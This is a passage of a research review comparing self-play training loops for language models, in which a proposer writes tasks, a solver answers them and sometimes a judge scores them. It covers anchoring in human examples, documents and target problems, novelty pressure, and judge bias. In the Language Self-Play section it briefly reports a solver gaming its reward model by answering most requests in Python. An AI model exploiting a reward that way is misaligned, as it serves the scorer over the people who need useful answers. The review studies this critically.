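*R-Zero* has no outside source of tasks or answers, but most of the methods meant to improve it have one. *Questioning the Questions* criticises *R-Diverse* for depending on a separate encoder and on an outside coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which is larger than the four-billion-parameter solver. These models affect which questions earn a reward, but they never supply an answer for the solver to learn.

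R-Quest depends on outside help more directly. Before the loop starts, its solver trains on 1,943 *R-Zero* questions labelled by GPT-5.6-Sol. The correct response is INVALID for the 1,141 invalid questions and GPT-5.6-Sol's own verified answer for the 802 valid ones. The solver receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer or a correct rejection, and −0.5 for rejecting a valid question. R-Quest makes no further calls to a stronger model, but examples from this set make up 10% of the solver's training data in every later round, so it continues to train on some reliable answers.

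The initial training raises the mathematics average only from 46.17 to 47.07, so it can't directly account for most of the gain. It is harder to tell whether the repeated 10% helps prevent the late collapse. It could keep the solver's judgments of correctness from drifting even if the validity check had no effect on the proposer. A run of ordinary *R-Zero* with the same 10% mixed in would separate the two effects, but the researchers don't report one. GPT-5.6-Sol also judged the validity of the questions in the final evaluation, so the solver learned the same standard that the evaluation applied.

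Prism gets its map from MATH, a collection of human-written problems, and Mishra acknowledges that the method isn't strictly free of outside data. The solver never sees those problems, but the reward steers the proposer towards the range of topics they cover. The paper says that the map uses the collection's training split but gives its size as about 12,500 problems, the size of the entire collection. If the map uses all of them, it includes the problems in MATH-500, and the reward steers the proposer towards the topics of a test on which the paper then reports Prism's score.

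Deng and colleagues supply a list of topics, and in one experiment they also have Claude Haiku 4.5 write and rewrite the questions, while the solver still produces its own pseudo-labels. The solver's average score rose from 47.57 to 49.60, so a better question writer can help even when it provides no answers. But nearly all of that rise comes from the 2024 AIME, where the score went from 6.67 to 20.00, or four more problems out of 30.

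*OCNR* seems to need the least help, since it measures novelty with the solver's own representations.

### Too much pressure for novelty

More variety doesn't always make a better solver. *Questioning the Questions* doubled K from 8 to 16, and the questions became more varied: in round four, the share of the five largest types was 16.8%, compared with 30.0% at K = 8. Yet the solver's mathematics average was lower than with K = 8 in all five rounds. The paper suggests that the stricter check also removes harder versions of familiar exercises. For example, a version of the ticket problem with three kinds of ticket might be the right next exercise for a solver that has only just learned to set up two equations, but the novelty check would probably treat it as a repeat.

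Errors by the judge could produce the same result. Suppose the frozen four-billion-parameter model wrongly matches 5% of unrelated pairs. A new question would then pass eight comparisons 66% of the time, but sixteen only 44% of the time. Raising K would withhold the reward from most new questions as well as the repeats, and the proposer would learn from a noisier signal. The paper gives no error rate for the pairwise judgements. Checking a few hundred of them by hand would show how much of the loss the judge's errors could explain.

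Mishra found a similar pattern when changing the weight on rarity in Prism.

| Weight on rarity | MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 78.32 |
| 3 | 79.80 |
| 5 | 81.02 |
| 8 | 78.80 |

Mishra attributes the low score at a weight of 8 to the proposer favoring obscure clusters over good questions. This is plausible because, under the formula, a larger weight lets rarity make up for a bigger departure from the ideal difficulty. But the score at a weight of 1 was also below *R-Zero*'s 79.60, and it isn't obvious how a mild preference for rare clusters could do harm. The four scores span 2.7 points and each has a standard error of 1.8, so the peak at 5 may be partly luck. Mishra also chose the weight using the same benchmark as the headline result.

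Vocabulary dropout gave a comparable result. The heavier mask produced the most varied questions but the weakest solver with the four-billion-parameter model. Neither Mishra nor *Questioning the Questions* reports whether the questions at the stronger setting were valid and suitably difficult, the qualities most likely to suffer when a proposer is pushed to vary its output.

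## Trials of anchoring tasks in human examples, documents and target problems

A novelty reward pushes a proposer away from what it has already written, but the proposer can still draw only on its own weights. Seed anchoring gives it outside material. Researchers have tried human-written questions, passages from documents, and problems that the solver can't yet solve. An anchor could determine a task's topic, format or difficulty, or ensure that its answer is correct, but in practice each kind does only some of these things.

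### Human examples in the proposer's prompt

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, add human examples to the *R-Zero* loop. Their method, R-Few, uses a pool of about 2,300 or 11,600 examples, a random 1% or 5% of WebInstruct, which is a collection of 232,000 questions and answers from the web. Each time the proposer writes a question, its prompt includes zero to five examples drawn at random from the pool and encourages it to go beyond them.

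The solver also trains on the human examples. It attempts both human and generated questions, and the loop keeps those with a success rate between 0.3 and 0.7. Human questions carry extra weight in the solver's reward. The human questions come with answers, but the generated ones still get pseudo-labels, so the examples help guide the topics and formats of new questions without making their answers more reliable.

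The proposer's reward is *R-Zero*'s uncertainty reward minus a repetition penalty. The paper also describes a term that measures how close a generated question is to the human ones, but neither the reward formula nor the algorithm includes it. If the loop didn't use that term, the human examples influence the proposer mainly through its prompt.

The table gives the average score on nine benchmarks of mathematics and general reasoning. General-Reasoner is a model that other researchers trained on all of WebInstruct.

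| Training | Human examples | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| *R-Zero* | 0 | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% | about 2,300 | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% | about 11,600 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner | 232,000 | 54.3 | 56.0 |

With the larger model, R-Few matches General-Reasoner using a twentieth of the human data. R-Few's small lead comes entirely from AMC, and General-Reasoner is ahead by 0.1 points on the other eight benchmarks. With the smaller model, the extra human data still gives General-Reasoner a 3.6-point lead.

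The cause of the gain over *R-Zero* is less clear. R-Few prompts for questions from any school or university subject, including history and literature, while *R-Zero* prompts only for mathematics questions. R-Few also trains the solver directly on human questions. Yu, Liang and colleagues did not test a version that keeps the human questions in training but removes them from the prompt, so the results don't show how much the anchoring contributed. When they stopped training the proposer, the larger model's mathematics average fell from 71.0 to 68.0, barely above *R-Zero*'s 67.6.

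The measure of variety was the number of distinct pairs of adjacent words. Under R-Zero, this score fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps. It then rose again, but the questions were becoming much longer, and longer questions contain more distinct pairs. Under R-Few, both the score and the length stayed steady. This is good evidence against a collapse in wording, but the measure can't detect a collapse in required skills, so the farm, theatre and chemistry problems would still score as varied.

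### Questions from documents the solver doesn't see

In *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), one model acts as both proposer and solver. The proposer reads a passage of up to 5,992 tokens, writes a question about it and takes the answer from the passage. The solver sees only the question, so it can't copy the answer. The passages come from 20,000 documents, some from mathematical web pages and some from a collection for general reasoning.

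The solver answers each question eight times. If p is the share of its answers that match the one from the passage, the proposer's reward is

exp(−(p(1 − p) − 0.25)² / 0.02).

The proposer receives a reward of 1 for a question that the solver gets right four times out of eight, 0.82 for one it gets right twice, and 0.04 for one it never gets right. If the question is invalid, meaning that the software can't parse it, the proposer receives a penalty of 0.1.

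SPICE's reward differs from the uncertainty reward when the solver is consistently wrong. Suppose six of the solver's eight answers agree with each other but none matches the passage. *R-Zero* would give the question half the maximum reward and train the solver on the wrong answer. SPICE would give the proposer almost no reward and the solver none. The passage therefore protects against label error, as long as it is correct and the proposer has read it correctly. The published experiments don't measure how often both conditions hold.

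Liu, Jin and colleagues report gains from SPICE for four base models on 11 benchmarks. Qwen3-4B rose from 35.8 to 44.9, compared with 39.5 under *R-Zero* and 40.7 under *Absolute Zero*. For the other three models, SPICE beat the better of those two methods by 2.2 to 3.5 points. However, some entries in the results table may be copying errors, because seven of SPICE's 11 scores for OctoThinker-8B equal the best competing score to the decimal place.

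A more direct test removed the documents from the loop, and the score fell from 43.9 to 40.7. (The main results give 44.9 for the version with documents, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.) But removing the documents takes away the source of topics and answers together with the solver's disadvantage. Showing the proposer a passage but labelling its questions by majority vote would separate the effect of the topics from that of the answers.

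The choice of reward still mattered when the loop used documents. With *Absolute Zero*'s reward, which is highest for questions that the solver rarely gets right, the loop with documents had a published average of 40.7, the same as the loop without them.

The documents don't fix how hard the questions are, and the proposer learned to make them harder. Liu, Jin and colleagues froze the solver at step 200 and gave it questions from later proposers, and its pass rate fell from 55% to 35%. When they froze the proposer instead, the pass rate of later solvers rose from 55% to 85%. These tests show that both the proposer and the solver changed, but not whether the questions stayed varied.

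### Stepping stones towards unsolved problems

A human example or a passage from a document gives the proposer something to write about. A target problem also gives it a goal, because the new tasks are supposed to help the solver solve that problem.

In *GASP*, Jana, Sancaktar and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to programming. From 601 problems in LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems, they kept as targets the 146 that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B couldn't solve in 100 attempts, either before training or at any saved point in several training runs. In each round, the proposer receives a target and writes an easier variant, called a lemma. It then receives only the lemma and writes a harder variant of it, called a lift. Hiding the target at that stage is meant to keep the proposer from copying its surface features.

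If p is the solver's success rate, the rewards are

lemma: [4p(1 − p)]⁵, for p from 0.3 to 0.7

lift: 10p × ((1 − p) / 0.9)⁹, for p from 0.1 to 0.5.

The proposer loses 0.5 outside those ranges. Its reward for a lemma is highest when the solver succeeds half the time. Its reward for a lift is 1 when the solver succeeds one time in ten, but only about 0.03 when the solver succeeds half the time.

The loop also rejects a task if its embedding has a cosine similarity above 0.95 with that of any previously accepted task. When Jana and colleagues removed this filter in one experiment, results varied much more between runs. They inspected the runs and attributed the variation to diversity collapse in some of them. This is the most direct evidence that an anchored proposer can still lose variety, since each lemma in those runs started from one of 146 different human problems.

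The model trained with GASP solved 33.7% of 216 later LiveCodeBench problems at least once in 20 attempts, compared with 31.2% for *Absolute Zero* and 29.7% for the untrained model. Training directly on the 601 human problems from which GASP drew its targets gave a similar result, 33.1%. Combining GASP with direct training gave 34.5%.

GASP also solved 11 of the 146 targets at some point in three runs, while *Absolute Zero* solved none. That comparison is circular, because Jana and colleagues had used the same *Absolute Zero* model to choose the targets, discarding any problem it could solve. A fairer comparison is with a variant of GASP that skips the lemma and asks for hard tasks immediately. That variant solved two targets, which suggests that the intermediate steps helped. However, a target that GASP solved at one checkpoint was often unsolved at the next.

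*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* uses theorems as targets. They are written in Lean, a language whose compiler can check a proof. For each of the 3,323 targets that the solver hasn't yet proved, the proposer writes one related but simpler theorem per round. Its reward is

(1 − solve rate) × guide score,

where the first factor becomes zero if the solver never succeeds or if the theorem is among the easiest 30% in the batch. The guide is a fixed copy of the starting model. It scores how closely the new theorem relates to the target and how cleanly the proposer has stated it.

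Three experiments show what the target and the guide each contribute:

| Version | Effect on the proposals | Effect on the solver |
|---|---|---|
| Target and guide | Length and form stay close to those of the targets | Projected to prove 67.1% of the targets eventually |
| Target, no guide | Over 80% have conclusions that join alternatives with "or", and conclusions grow to nearly ten times the targets' length | Projected to prove 65.5% |
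| Neither | Many are suitably difficult | No better than training on the targets alone |
| Target and guide, proposer never trained | Fewer remain useful as the solver improves | Better than training on the targets alone, but worse than without the guide |

Most of the benefit came from showing the proposer a target. Without targets, it found many theorems that challenged the solver, but practising on them didn't help the solver prove the target problems. The guide's further gain of 1.6 points is less certain, because the projected values can shift by about 1.1 points depending on which data points are included in the fit. The guide had a much larger effect on the form of the theorems. Without it, the proposer used one rewarded format almost every time, even though each prompt contained a different target.

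### What each anchor fixes

| Method | Topic | Format | Difficulty | Truth of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Few | Suggested by up to five examples | Suggested by the examples | Left to the reward | Human answers for human questions, pseudo-labels for the rest |
| SPICE | Limited by the passage | Multiple choice or a short answer | Left to the reward | Taken from the passage |
| GASP | Suggested by the target | Three kinds of programming task | Instructions to simplify or complicate, then the reward | Checked by running code |
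| Self-guided self-play | Suggested by the target and scored by the guide | A Lean theorem | An instruction to simplify, then the reward | Checked by the Lean compiler |

Of these anchors, only passages supply answers to the generated tasks. In the two loops with target problems, a program would check the answers even without a target. In all four methods, a reward based on the solver's results determines the final level of difficulty, and the same kind of reward can favour one type of task in a loop without anchors.

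### One seed over several rounds

Liu, Jin and colleagues publish two questions that their proposer generated from the same passage about the solar system, one early in training and one late. The last two questions below are invented examples of how the series could continue.

- Step 50: What is the diameter of the Moon? The passage gives the answer, 3,475 km.
- Step 480: An alien moon is 3,475 km wide, orbits at 374,000 km and exactly covers a star the size of the Sun. How far away is the star? It is about 150 million km away.
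- Later, from the same passage: A coin 2 cm wide, held 70 cm from the eye, exactly covers a clock face 3 m wide. How far away is the clock? It is 105 m away.
- Later still, from a passage about surveying: A stick 1 m tall casts a shadow 1.5 m long. How tall is a tower whose shadow is 60 m long? It is 40 m tall.

The questions progress from looking up a number to working with proportions. After that, the story changes each time, but the solver always sets one ratio equal to another. If the solver's answers to such questions keep disagreeing with each other, the questions keep earning the proposer a high reward. The same passage could have led to a question about volumes or about the scale of a model. The last question uses the same method with a new passage, so drawing fresh documents would not prevent this kind of narrowing.

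The usual checks would probably miss it. These questions share few words, so R-Few's word-pair score would stay high. GASP's filter rejects only near-copies, with a similarity threshold of 0.95, and an encoder would normally score a question about a coin and one about a tower far below that.

One of the examples published by Jana and colleagues illustrates a related weakness of target problems. The target problem is set on a grid with magnets in some cells. A man in iron armour moves from cell to cell but gets stuck as soon as he is next to a magnet. The task is to find the largest number of cells he can reach from any starting point. The lemma asks for the largest connected group of open cells. The lift adds diagonal connections and more complicated walls.

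All three tasks involve searching a grid. The target is hard because the character can enter a cell beside a magnet but can't leave it, so one such cell can belong to several reachable areas. Neither generated task has that feature, so a proposer could write many harder versions of the lemma without getting any closer to the target. Jana and colleagues acknowledge that they don't check whether the generated tasks lead toward the target. They add that models often borrow a problem's surface story instead of its underlying concept, and often make a task harder just by adding constraints.

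### How many seeds, how varied and how fresh

Only R-Few compares different numbers of seeds, using pools of 1% and 5% of WebInstruct. The average score was higher with the 5% pool, by 0.8 points for the smaller model and 1.6 for the larger. The 5% pool also gave the solver more human questions to train on, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having more seeds in the prompt.

The evidence that the kind of seed examples matters is better. Yu, Liang and colleagues drew the human examples from one subject at a time and tested the models on the subject categories of MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Examples from a subject tended to help most in that subject. Mathematics examples helped widely, and there were strong links between mathematics and physics and between business and economics.

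SPICE showed the same pattern with documents:

| Documents | Mathematics | General reasoning | Published overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reasoning only | 44.4 | 37.0 | 41.7 |
| Mathematics only | 53.4 | 29.8 | 43.2 |
| Both | 50.6 | 35.0 | 44.9 |

Liu, Jin and colleagues conclude that the combination is best overall. However, the overall average covers seven mathematics benchmarks and four general ones, so the scores for mathematics documents imply an average of 44.8, not 43.2. If the two category scores are right, mixing the seed documents made the solver broader, with better general reasoning and somewhat worse mathematics, but barely raised its overall average.

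Nobody has directly compared fresh seeds with a fixed set. Liu, Qi and colleagues doubt that a fixed set is enough, because they expect its material to be too hard early on and routine later. They want the proposer to choose new material in each round based on what the solver gets wrong. But they accept that a model can keep asking harder questions about the same document, as SPICE's two questions about the solar system show.

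Existing loops reuse their seeds to very different degrees. SPICE draws 128 documents at each of 640 steps, so it uses each of its 20,000 documents about four times. R-Few has a smaller pool but combines the examples differently each time, and even 2,300 examples can form hundreds of trillions of sets of five. GASP keeps the same 146 targets throughout, which Jana and colleagues list as a limitation. Self-guided self-play stops writing stepping-stone problems for a target once the solver has proved it, so the proposer works only on the remaining targets, and no new ones are added.

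*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* offers some indirect evidence about reusing targets. It went through its targets more than 230 times, and the solver was still proving new ones late in the run. With an untrained proposer, the same targets yielded fewer and fewer useful theorems. A fixed set of targets can therefore stay useful for a long time if the proposer keeps learning. SPICE and R-Few also did worse with a frozen proposer. In Deng and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, a frozen proposer did nearly as well as *R-Zero* or better, but those runs lasted only three rounds.

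A simple, direct test in a loop like SPICE would show whether fresh documents lead to new kinds of question or only to new stories. One run could draw all 81,920 passages from a fixed set of 1,000 documents, while another used a new document every time. Researchers would measure the skills that each run's questions require as well as its benchmark scores.

### The objection from human bias

Mishra objects that R-Few's variety comes from outside the loop. On this view, the examples bias the proposer towards the topics that people chose to collect, and the method continues to need labelled data. A loop that can only rearrange human topics would also lose one of the main attractions of self-training, the possibility that a model goes beyond the problems people have thought to write.

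Some evidence supports the claim about bias. R-Few's seeds help most in their own subject, and self-guided self-play keeps its theorems close to the targets in length and form. The guide in self-guided self-play also reflects human taste, because the researchers read generated theorems during a long test run and revised the guide's instructions to give lower scores to theorems with the flaws they had noticed. Yu, Liang and colleagues see the same influence as an advantage, since it lets developers choose which skills a model learns.

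The claim about continuing access is weaker. R-Few needs to keep its pool of 2,300 labelled questions, but the pool is small and R-Few doesn't need new labels during training. SPICE uses documents and needs no labelled questions.

Loops that put no human examples in the prompt can still use outside material. Prism takes its map of topics from human-written problems, so Mishra doesn't call it strictly data-free, and R-Quest trains on answers from a stronger model. It is less clear whether *Absolute Zero*, which its developers advertise as training with "zero data", uses outside material. Jana and colleagues say it starts from 256 simple seed questions, but Zhao and colleagues supplied only one function, so the model may have written those questions itself. All of these loops also start from models that learned from human text. The base model's habits are a bias too, and they determine which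 tasks it writes when the anchor is removed.

*OpenSIR* (2025) offers some evidence that a self-training loop can go beyond familiar human problem collections. With a reward for diversity, its problems reached areas of an embedding space that the training sets of MATH and GSM8K don't cover, and the number of distinct mathematical concepts rose from 3,328 to 5,914. The average mathematics score also rose, from 26.84 to 29.57, so the additional problems were useful as well as unfamiliar. However, the two collections cover only a small part of human mathematics, and a problem outside both may still be an ordinary textbook exercise.

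None of these papers reports the comparison needed to tell whether anchors make a proposer drop types of task that it would otherwise have written. That comparison would take samples from an anchored and an unanchored proposer in the same round and sort them into the same set of types.

### Comparisons at unequal data and compute

R-Few and SPICE used the same two Qwen3 base models, but their published scores make them hard to rank reliably. On R-Few's nine benchmarks, SPICE leads by 0.7 points with the smaller model and trails R-Few's 5% version by 1.3 with the larger. However, Yu, Liang and colleagues took SPICE's scores from the SPICE paper, and the two papers report different scores for *R-Zero*. With the smaller model, R-Zero averages 48.2 on these nine benchmarks in one paper and 46.6 in the other. That difference is about as large as the gain from R-Few's 1% pool.

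R-Few and SPICE also differ in their outside material and amount of training. R-Few had up to 11,600 labelled questions, and SPICE had 20,000 unlabelled documents. R-Few's solver trained for 100 steps with batches of 512, while SPICE ran for 640 steps with batches of 128. SPICE also allowed up to 1,024 attempts to write a valid question for each document.

The comparison between GASP and *Absolute Zero* is unfair to both methods. GASP ran for about 50 rounds and was still improving, while *Absolute Zero* had trained for 350 steps. But each GASP round takes more work, and Jana and colleagues picked GASP's best checkpoint using the same 216 problems that they used for the final scores. The 2.5-point gap amounts to only five or six problems.

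*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* has the best-controlled comparison, between self-guided self-play and ordinary reinforcement learning on the same 3,323 theorems. It plots each method's progress against the number of outputs the models generate, and self-guided self-play stays ahead throughout. This is good evidence that, for formal proofs, writing intermediate problems that lead towards human ones can be more useful than spending the same effort on the human problems directly.

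R-Few has no equivalent baseline. Much of the 5% version's gain may come from the 11,600 human questions in the solver's training set, especially since Rahman and colleagues found that a small Qwen model could improve a great deal from only eight problems. Training a solver on R-Few's human questions alone, for the same number of steps, would show whether the solver needs the anchored proposer.

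## Loops in which the same model also judges the work

The Lean compiler, the passages in SPICE and R-Few's human questions all give a loop some information that the model didn't produce. A loop has the least outside correction when one model sets a task, attempts it and scores its own attempt. Developers want such loops because many requests have no automatic checker. No program can decide whether a eulogy suits the person who died or whether a holiday plan is good.

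Researchers know less about these loops than about the others. Yu and colleagues surveyed work on self-play and found that most of it deals with checkable tasks, such as mathematics and code. They expect a proposer without a checker to favour clean, familiar tasks over rarer ones, such as requests that depend on a subtle metaphor. The proposer also has no success rate to guide it, so its tasks may swing between trivial and far too hard. Yu and colleagues argue for these effects but didn't track task variety from round to round in any such loop.

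### How a judge could narrow the tasks

Suppose a proposer writes two kinds of request equally often. One kind asks for a list, such as five ways to save water at home. The other asks for a poem whose narrator is wrong about something and never notices. The judge could narrow this mix in three steps:

1. The judge gives the list requests, or the answers to them, higher scores than they deserve, because their form is familiar.
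2. The scores count towards the proposer's reward or decide which tasks enter the training pool, so lists become more common.
3. The three roles share weights, so training on more lists also changes the judge, and its preference for lists grows.

In some loops, the scores affect the proposer by design. Researchers have also measured bias in how judges score answers. The claims that judges overrate familiar tasks, and that shared weights make such a preference grow, are still conjecture.

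### Scores for length, layout and tone

Yu and colleagues tested nine judges on 150 examples where length, formatting or tone could mislead them, with 50 of each kind. For four of the judges, the table gives the share of cases in which each preferred the better answer. Choosing at random would score 0.5. The last column gives the average when the judge also received a rubric, a written list of criteria.

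| Judge | Length | Formatting | Tone | Average | Average with rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| RM-R1, a reward model | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |

GPT-4o-mini chose the worse answer in 38 of the 50 cases that tested the effect of length, far more often than chance would explain. Yu and colleagues picked examples likely to mislead a judge, so the scores don't show how often judges err on ordinary answers. The test also doesn't directly measure anything about tasks. A bias towards tidy answers could still affect which tasks the proposer sets if the proposer's reward rises with the answers' scores, because some tasks tend to produce tidy answers.

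The rubric helped every judge. But a rubric also specifies which forms deserve a high score, so it can replace the judge's own preference with the developers'.

### From the judge's score to the task pool

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Evolve*, used one three-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, as proposer, solver and judge. The judge scores each question for quality and each of five sampled answers for correctness, without a reference answer. The proposer's reward is

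(quality + difficulty + format) / 3,

where difficulty is one minus the average score of the answers, and format checks that the software can extract the question.

Under the rubric, only clear, solvable and concise questions get the top marks. Ambiguous questions get a middling score, and questions that are contradictory, unsolvable or "too open-ended" get the lowest. A question enters the pool only if its quality score is at least 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1.

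This filter controls which questions the solver trains on, but the proposer gets its reward whether or not a question passes. Suppose a broken question gets 0.2 for quality and its answers average 0.1. With full marks for format, its reward is (0.2 + 0.9 + 1) / 3 = 0.7. A sound question with a quality of 0.9 and answers that average 0.8 also earns 0.7. The filter keeps the broken question out of the pool, but the reward does not discourage the proposer from writing others like it. The reward also has no repetition penalty, and the training settings include no penalty for moving away from the original model.

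Even a slight bias in the judge could change the mix of tasks when scores fall near the passing threshold. Suppose the list and poem requests are equally good, but the judge scores lists 7 or 8 out of 10 and poems 6 or 7, with each score equally likely. If the passing score is 7, every list and half of the poems enter the pool. A proposer that writes both kinds equally often then produces a pool that is two-thirds lists. If half of the new tasks instead rework a task from the pool and keep its kind, the share of lists settles at about 78%. If all of them do, the poems' share shrinks towards zero. These shifts can happen without any change in the proposer's weights.

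Chen, Wang and colleagues' proposer reworks old questions in a similar way. Its prompt contains a reference question from the pool and an instruction to keep the type of reasoning but change the surface details. Measures based on a question's text tend to miss that the newly worded question tests an old skill.

They compared several versions of the loop. One began with 16 questions the model had written. The others began with 967 human-written questions, without their answers, and differed in how often the proposer saw a reference.

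| Version | Average on 22 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 55.33 |
| 16 self-written questions, reference half the time | 58.51 |
| 967 human questions, never a reference | 58.18 |
| 967 human questions, reference half the time | 59.87 |
| 967 human questions, always a reference | 57.11 |

The version that always reworked an old question gained the least, as we'd expect if reworking narrows the pool. However, the differences are small, the scores have no error bars, and the paper includes no measure of variety. Chen, Wang and colleagues report that the pool kept growing for more than 250 training steps. This shows that the judge kept accepting questions, but it doesn't show how varied the new ones were.

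Removing the quality filter lowered the average score from 59.87 to 56.15. Most of the loss was on the eight benchmarks unrelated to the human questions, where the average fell from 43.96 to 35.55. (The published average is 33.14, but the individual scores average 35.55.) The average on the 14 related benchmarks fell by only about one point. The filter therefore seems to protect broad skills, but we can't tell from the scores whether the unfiltered pool was less varied or contained more broken questions.

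The filter isn't reliable on every question. Chen, Wang and colleagues publish one that the judge scored highly, a multiple-choice question about the best salt solution for a sore throat that also has a neutral pH. Two of the four options add baking soda to make the solution neutral, although salt water is already roughly neutral and baking soda makes it alkaline. The four precise recipes make the question look like an exam item, but it has no clear right answer. A preference for familiar forms would produce this kind of error, though one example can't establish that the judge has that bias.

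In the published example of a low score, the judge correctly marked down a sequence of shapes with no discernible rule.

The proposer can also drift in the opposite direction. Chen, Wang and colleagues warn that with poor prompts and settings, it may write only open-ended writing questions, which makes the model worse on most benchmarks. They don't report how often this happened. In their final prompts, they instruct the proposer to avoid subjective writing, and their rubric gives very open-ended questions the lowest marks. The loop therefore avoids this collapse by excluding many of the requests that most need a model as judge.

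### What passes between the roles

*Multi-Agent Evolve* offers some evidence that training a model in one role changes how it performs in another. When Chen, Wang and colleagues stopped training the solver but continued to train the proposer and the judge, the model's average benchmark score still rose from 55.33 to 57.79. The benchmarks test only the model's answers, so training the other two roles must have changed how it answered, unless the rise was noise. The model may only have become better at following the required format. The result does not show that a preference for certain tasks carries over from one role to another.

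Nothing in the loop trains the judge to be accurate. It earns its full reward for any output with exactly one readable score, so a judge that gave every question an 8 would earn as much as a careful one. Other loops train the judge on its own consistency or confidence, but Liu and colleagues point out that neither guarantees a better judge. They warn of "self-delusion" in loops that never bring in correct answers to recalibrate the judge.

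Turning off the judge's training lowered the average by 2.63 points, but this doesn't show what a fixed judge would do, because the judge shares its weights with the proposer and the solver and its scores can still change as they learn. A more informative test would be to save a copy of the judge before training and have it score the questions from every round. If the current judge gave the most common types of question increasingly higher scores than the saved copy did, its scoring would be drifting along with the tasks. Chen, Wang and colleagues don't report such a test.

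### Language Self-Play and the missing quality score

A frozen judge rules out that kind of drift. Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, used one in a loop for open-ended instructions. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct writes the instructions and answers them. An outside reward model, which other researchers had trained on preference data, scores each answer. A frozen copy of the original Llama model adds a quality score of up to seven points for the instruction and answer together. The proposer's reward is

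average quality score − average score from the reward model.

The proposer therefore earns most when the frozen copy scores the exchange highly but the reward model gives the answers low scores. Two of the seven points depend on the instruction alone, one if the task is easy to identify and another if the instruction is "clear, specific, and well-structured". The other five depend on the answer, so the proposer also gains from instructions that the solver can answer in a pleasing style.

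Kuba and colleagues added the quality score because the loop sometimes degenerated into what they call "adversarial nonsense". They don't describe what the proposed tasks looked like when this happened, or how often it did. The September 2025 paper does describe the solver exploiting a particular reward model, which scored answers in Python highly. The solver answered most requests in Python, whether or not that was helpful. Stash's *Trend 1 — Self-play, but only with an Anchor*, an online overview of workshop papers, reports that training without the quality score "collapsed into Python-class gibberish", which could suggest that the proposed tasks, rather than the answers, turned into Python.

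The researchers saw the Python answers when they used an early reward model from OpenAssistant. For the published comparison they used a more reliable one, and the version without a quality score didn't collapse. It won 40.1% of comparisons with the original model on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, while the version with the score won 40.6%. (A model no better than the original would win about a third, because many comparisons are ties.) The quality score mattered more when training started from a model already trained on Alpaca, an existing set of instructions. That model's win rate was 40.9%. Further training raised it to 43.1% with the quality score and lowered it to 40.0% without it.

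The evidence about the tasks themselves is limited to three examples:

- After 500 updates, the proposer asked how Montessori and traditional classrooms differ in their approach to student-led projects.
- After 1,000, it wrote "Follow these steps to build a functional submarine", then listed requirements for depth, air supply and surfacing time, but no steps.
- After 1,500, it asked for a new programming language that combines Python and Haskell, in under 1,000 characters and without external dependencies.

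The last two tasks open almost identically and are difficult because they combine many constraints, much like *R-Zero*'s later questions. The submarine task also refers to steps it doesn't include. Three tasks are too few to establish a trend, and the paper doesn't measure variety round by round.

The model improved most on Vicuna, a set of 80 conversational prompts within AlpacaEval. Starting from the model trained on Alpaca, the loop with the quality score raised the win rate there from 28.7% to 46.3%. But performance fell on Koala, which consists of requests like those that people type into a chatbot. Kuba and colleagues suggest that the loop biases its tasks towards "a structured, orderly style", and they call for more diverse tasks.

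Their rubric rewards that style directly, so the judge may well have contributed to it, but the base model may also write that way by default. Comparing the instructions from the versions with and without the quality score would separate the two explanations. The training penalty in this loop always uses the original model as its reference, which limits how far either version can move from that model's habits.

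For open-ended requests, the clearest variety figures come from single batches of generated tasks rather than from training. Yu and colleagues compared ways of using 175 human-written instructions as seeds, generating 1,000 requests with each method. Drawing on the whole seed set gave a Vendi score of 29.1, compared with 12.0 for the best model without seeds. The seed set scored 20.0, but its smaller size makes that figure hard to compare. Expanding a few examples at a time, or rewriting a single one, kept the requests closer to the seed set's variety. A loop with a biased judge might still lose this variety in later rounds.

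### Tools and agreement in Agent0

A model that can call tools gets information from outside the loop, even if it still judges the final answer itself. *Agent0* (2025) starts a proposer and a solver from the same base model and gives the solver external tools. To keep challenging the solver as it gets better at using them, the proposer has to write more complex tasks that require tools. The method raised the scores of an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by 18% in mathematics and 24% in general reasoning.

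According to Stash, the proposer's reward adds a term for tool use to an uncertainty reward and a BLEU-based repetition penalty like those in *R-Zero*. The reward uses agreement among the answers instead of a judge's score, so a preference for well-formatted tasks cannot directly affect it.

The reward suggests that tools affect the range of tasks in two ways, though this is an inference and not a reported result. A solver that can run code will usually give the same answer every time to a long multiplication, so such tasks stop earning the uncertainty reward and the proposer has to generate other kinds. But the reward term for tool use favours tasks that suit the available tools. If the main tool runs code, this term encourages the proposer to turn every subject into a calculation. The repetition penalty would do little to stop this, since calculations about rents, orbits and recipes share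 few words.

### When a program judges the work

In *EVE* (Heng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, a program determines every answer, so if the tasks in a loop like this still lose variety, a biased judge can't be the cause. The proposer looks at an image and writes a Python function that edits it, along with four sets of settings. Running the function with these settings produces four edited images, and the solver has to match settings to images or images to settings.

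The proposer starts with four human-written examples, which cut an image into a jigsaw, rotate it, crop it or draw a box on it. Each prompt contains two examples from a queue, which grows to hold the 50 best programs of suitable difficulty and excludes close copies. The proposer also loses reward for repetition. For each image it writes four programs, and BLEU sorts them into clusters. If p is the share of the four that fall in a program's cluster, then

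penalty = (p − lowest p) / (highest p − lowest p).

If three of the four programs are alike, those three receive the full penalty and the fourth receives none. If all four are alike, the formula becomes 0/0. Even a fixed penalty would have no effect, because training compares only those four programs with each other. The penalty therefore works only while the proposer still varies its programs for an image.

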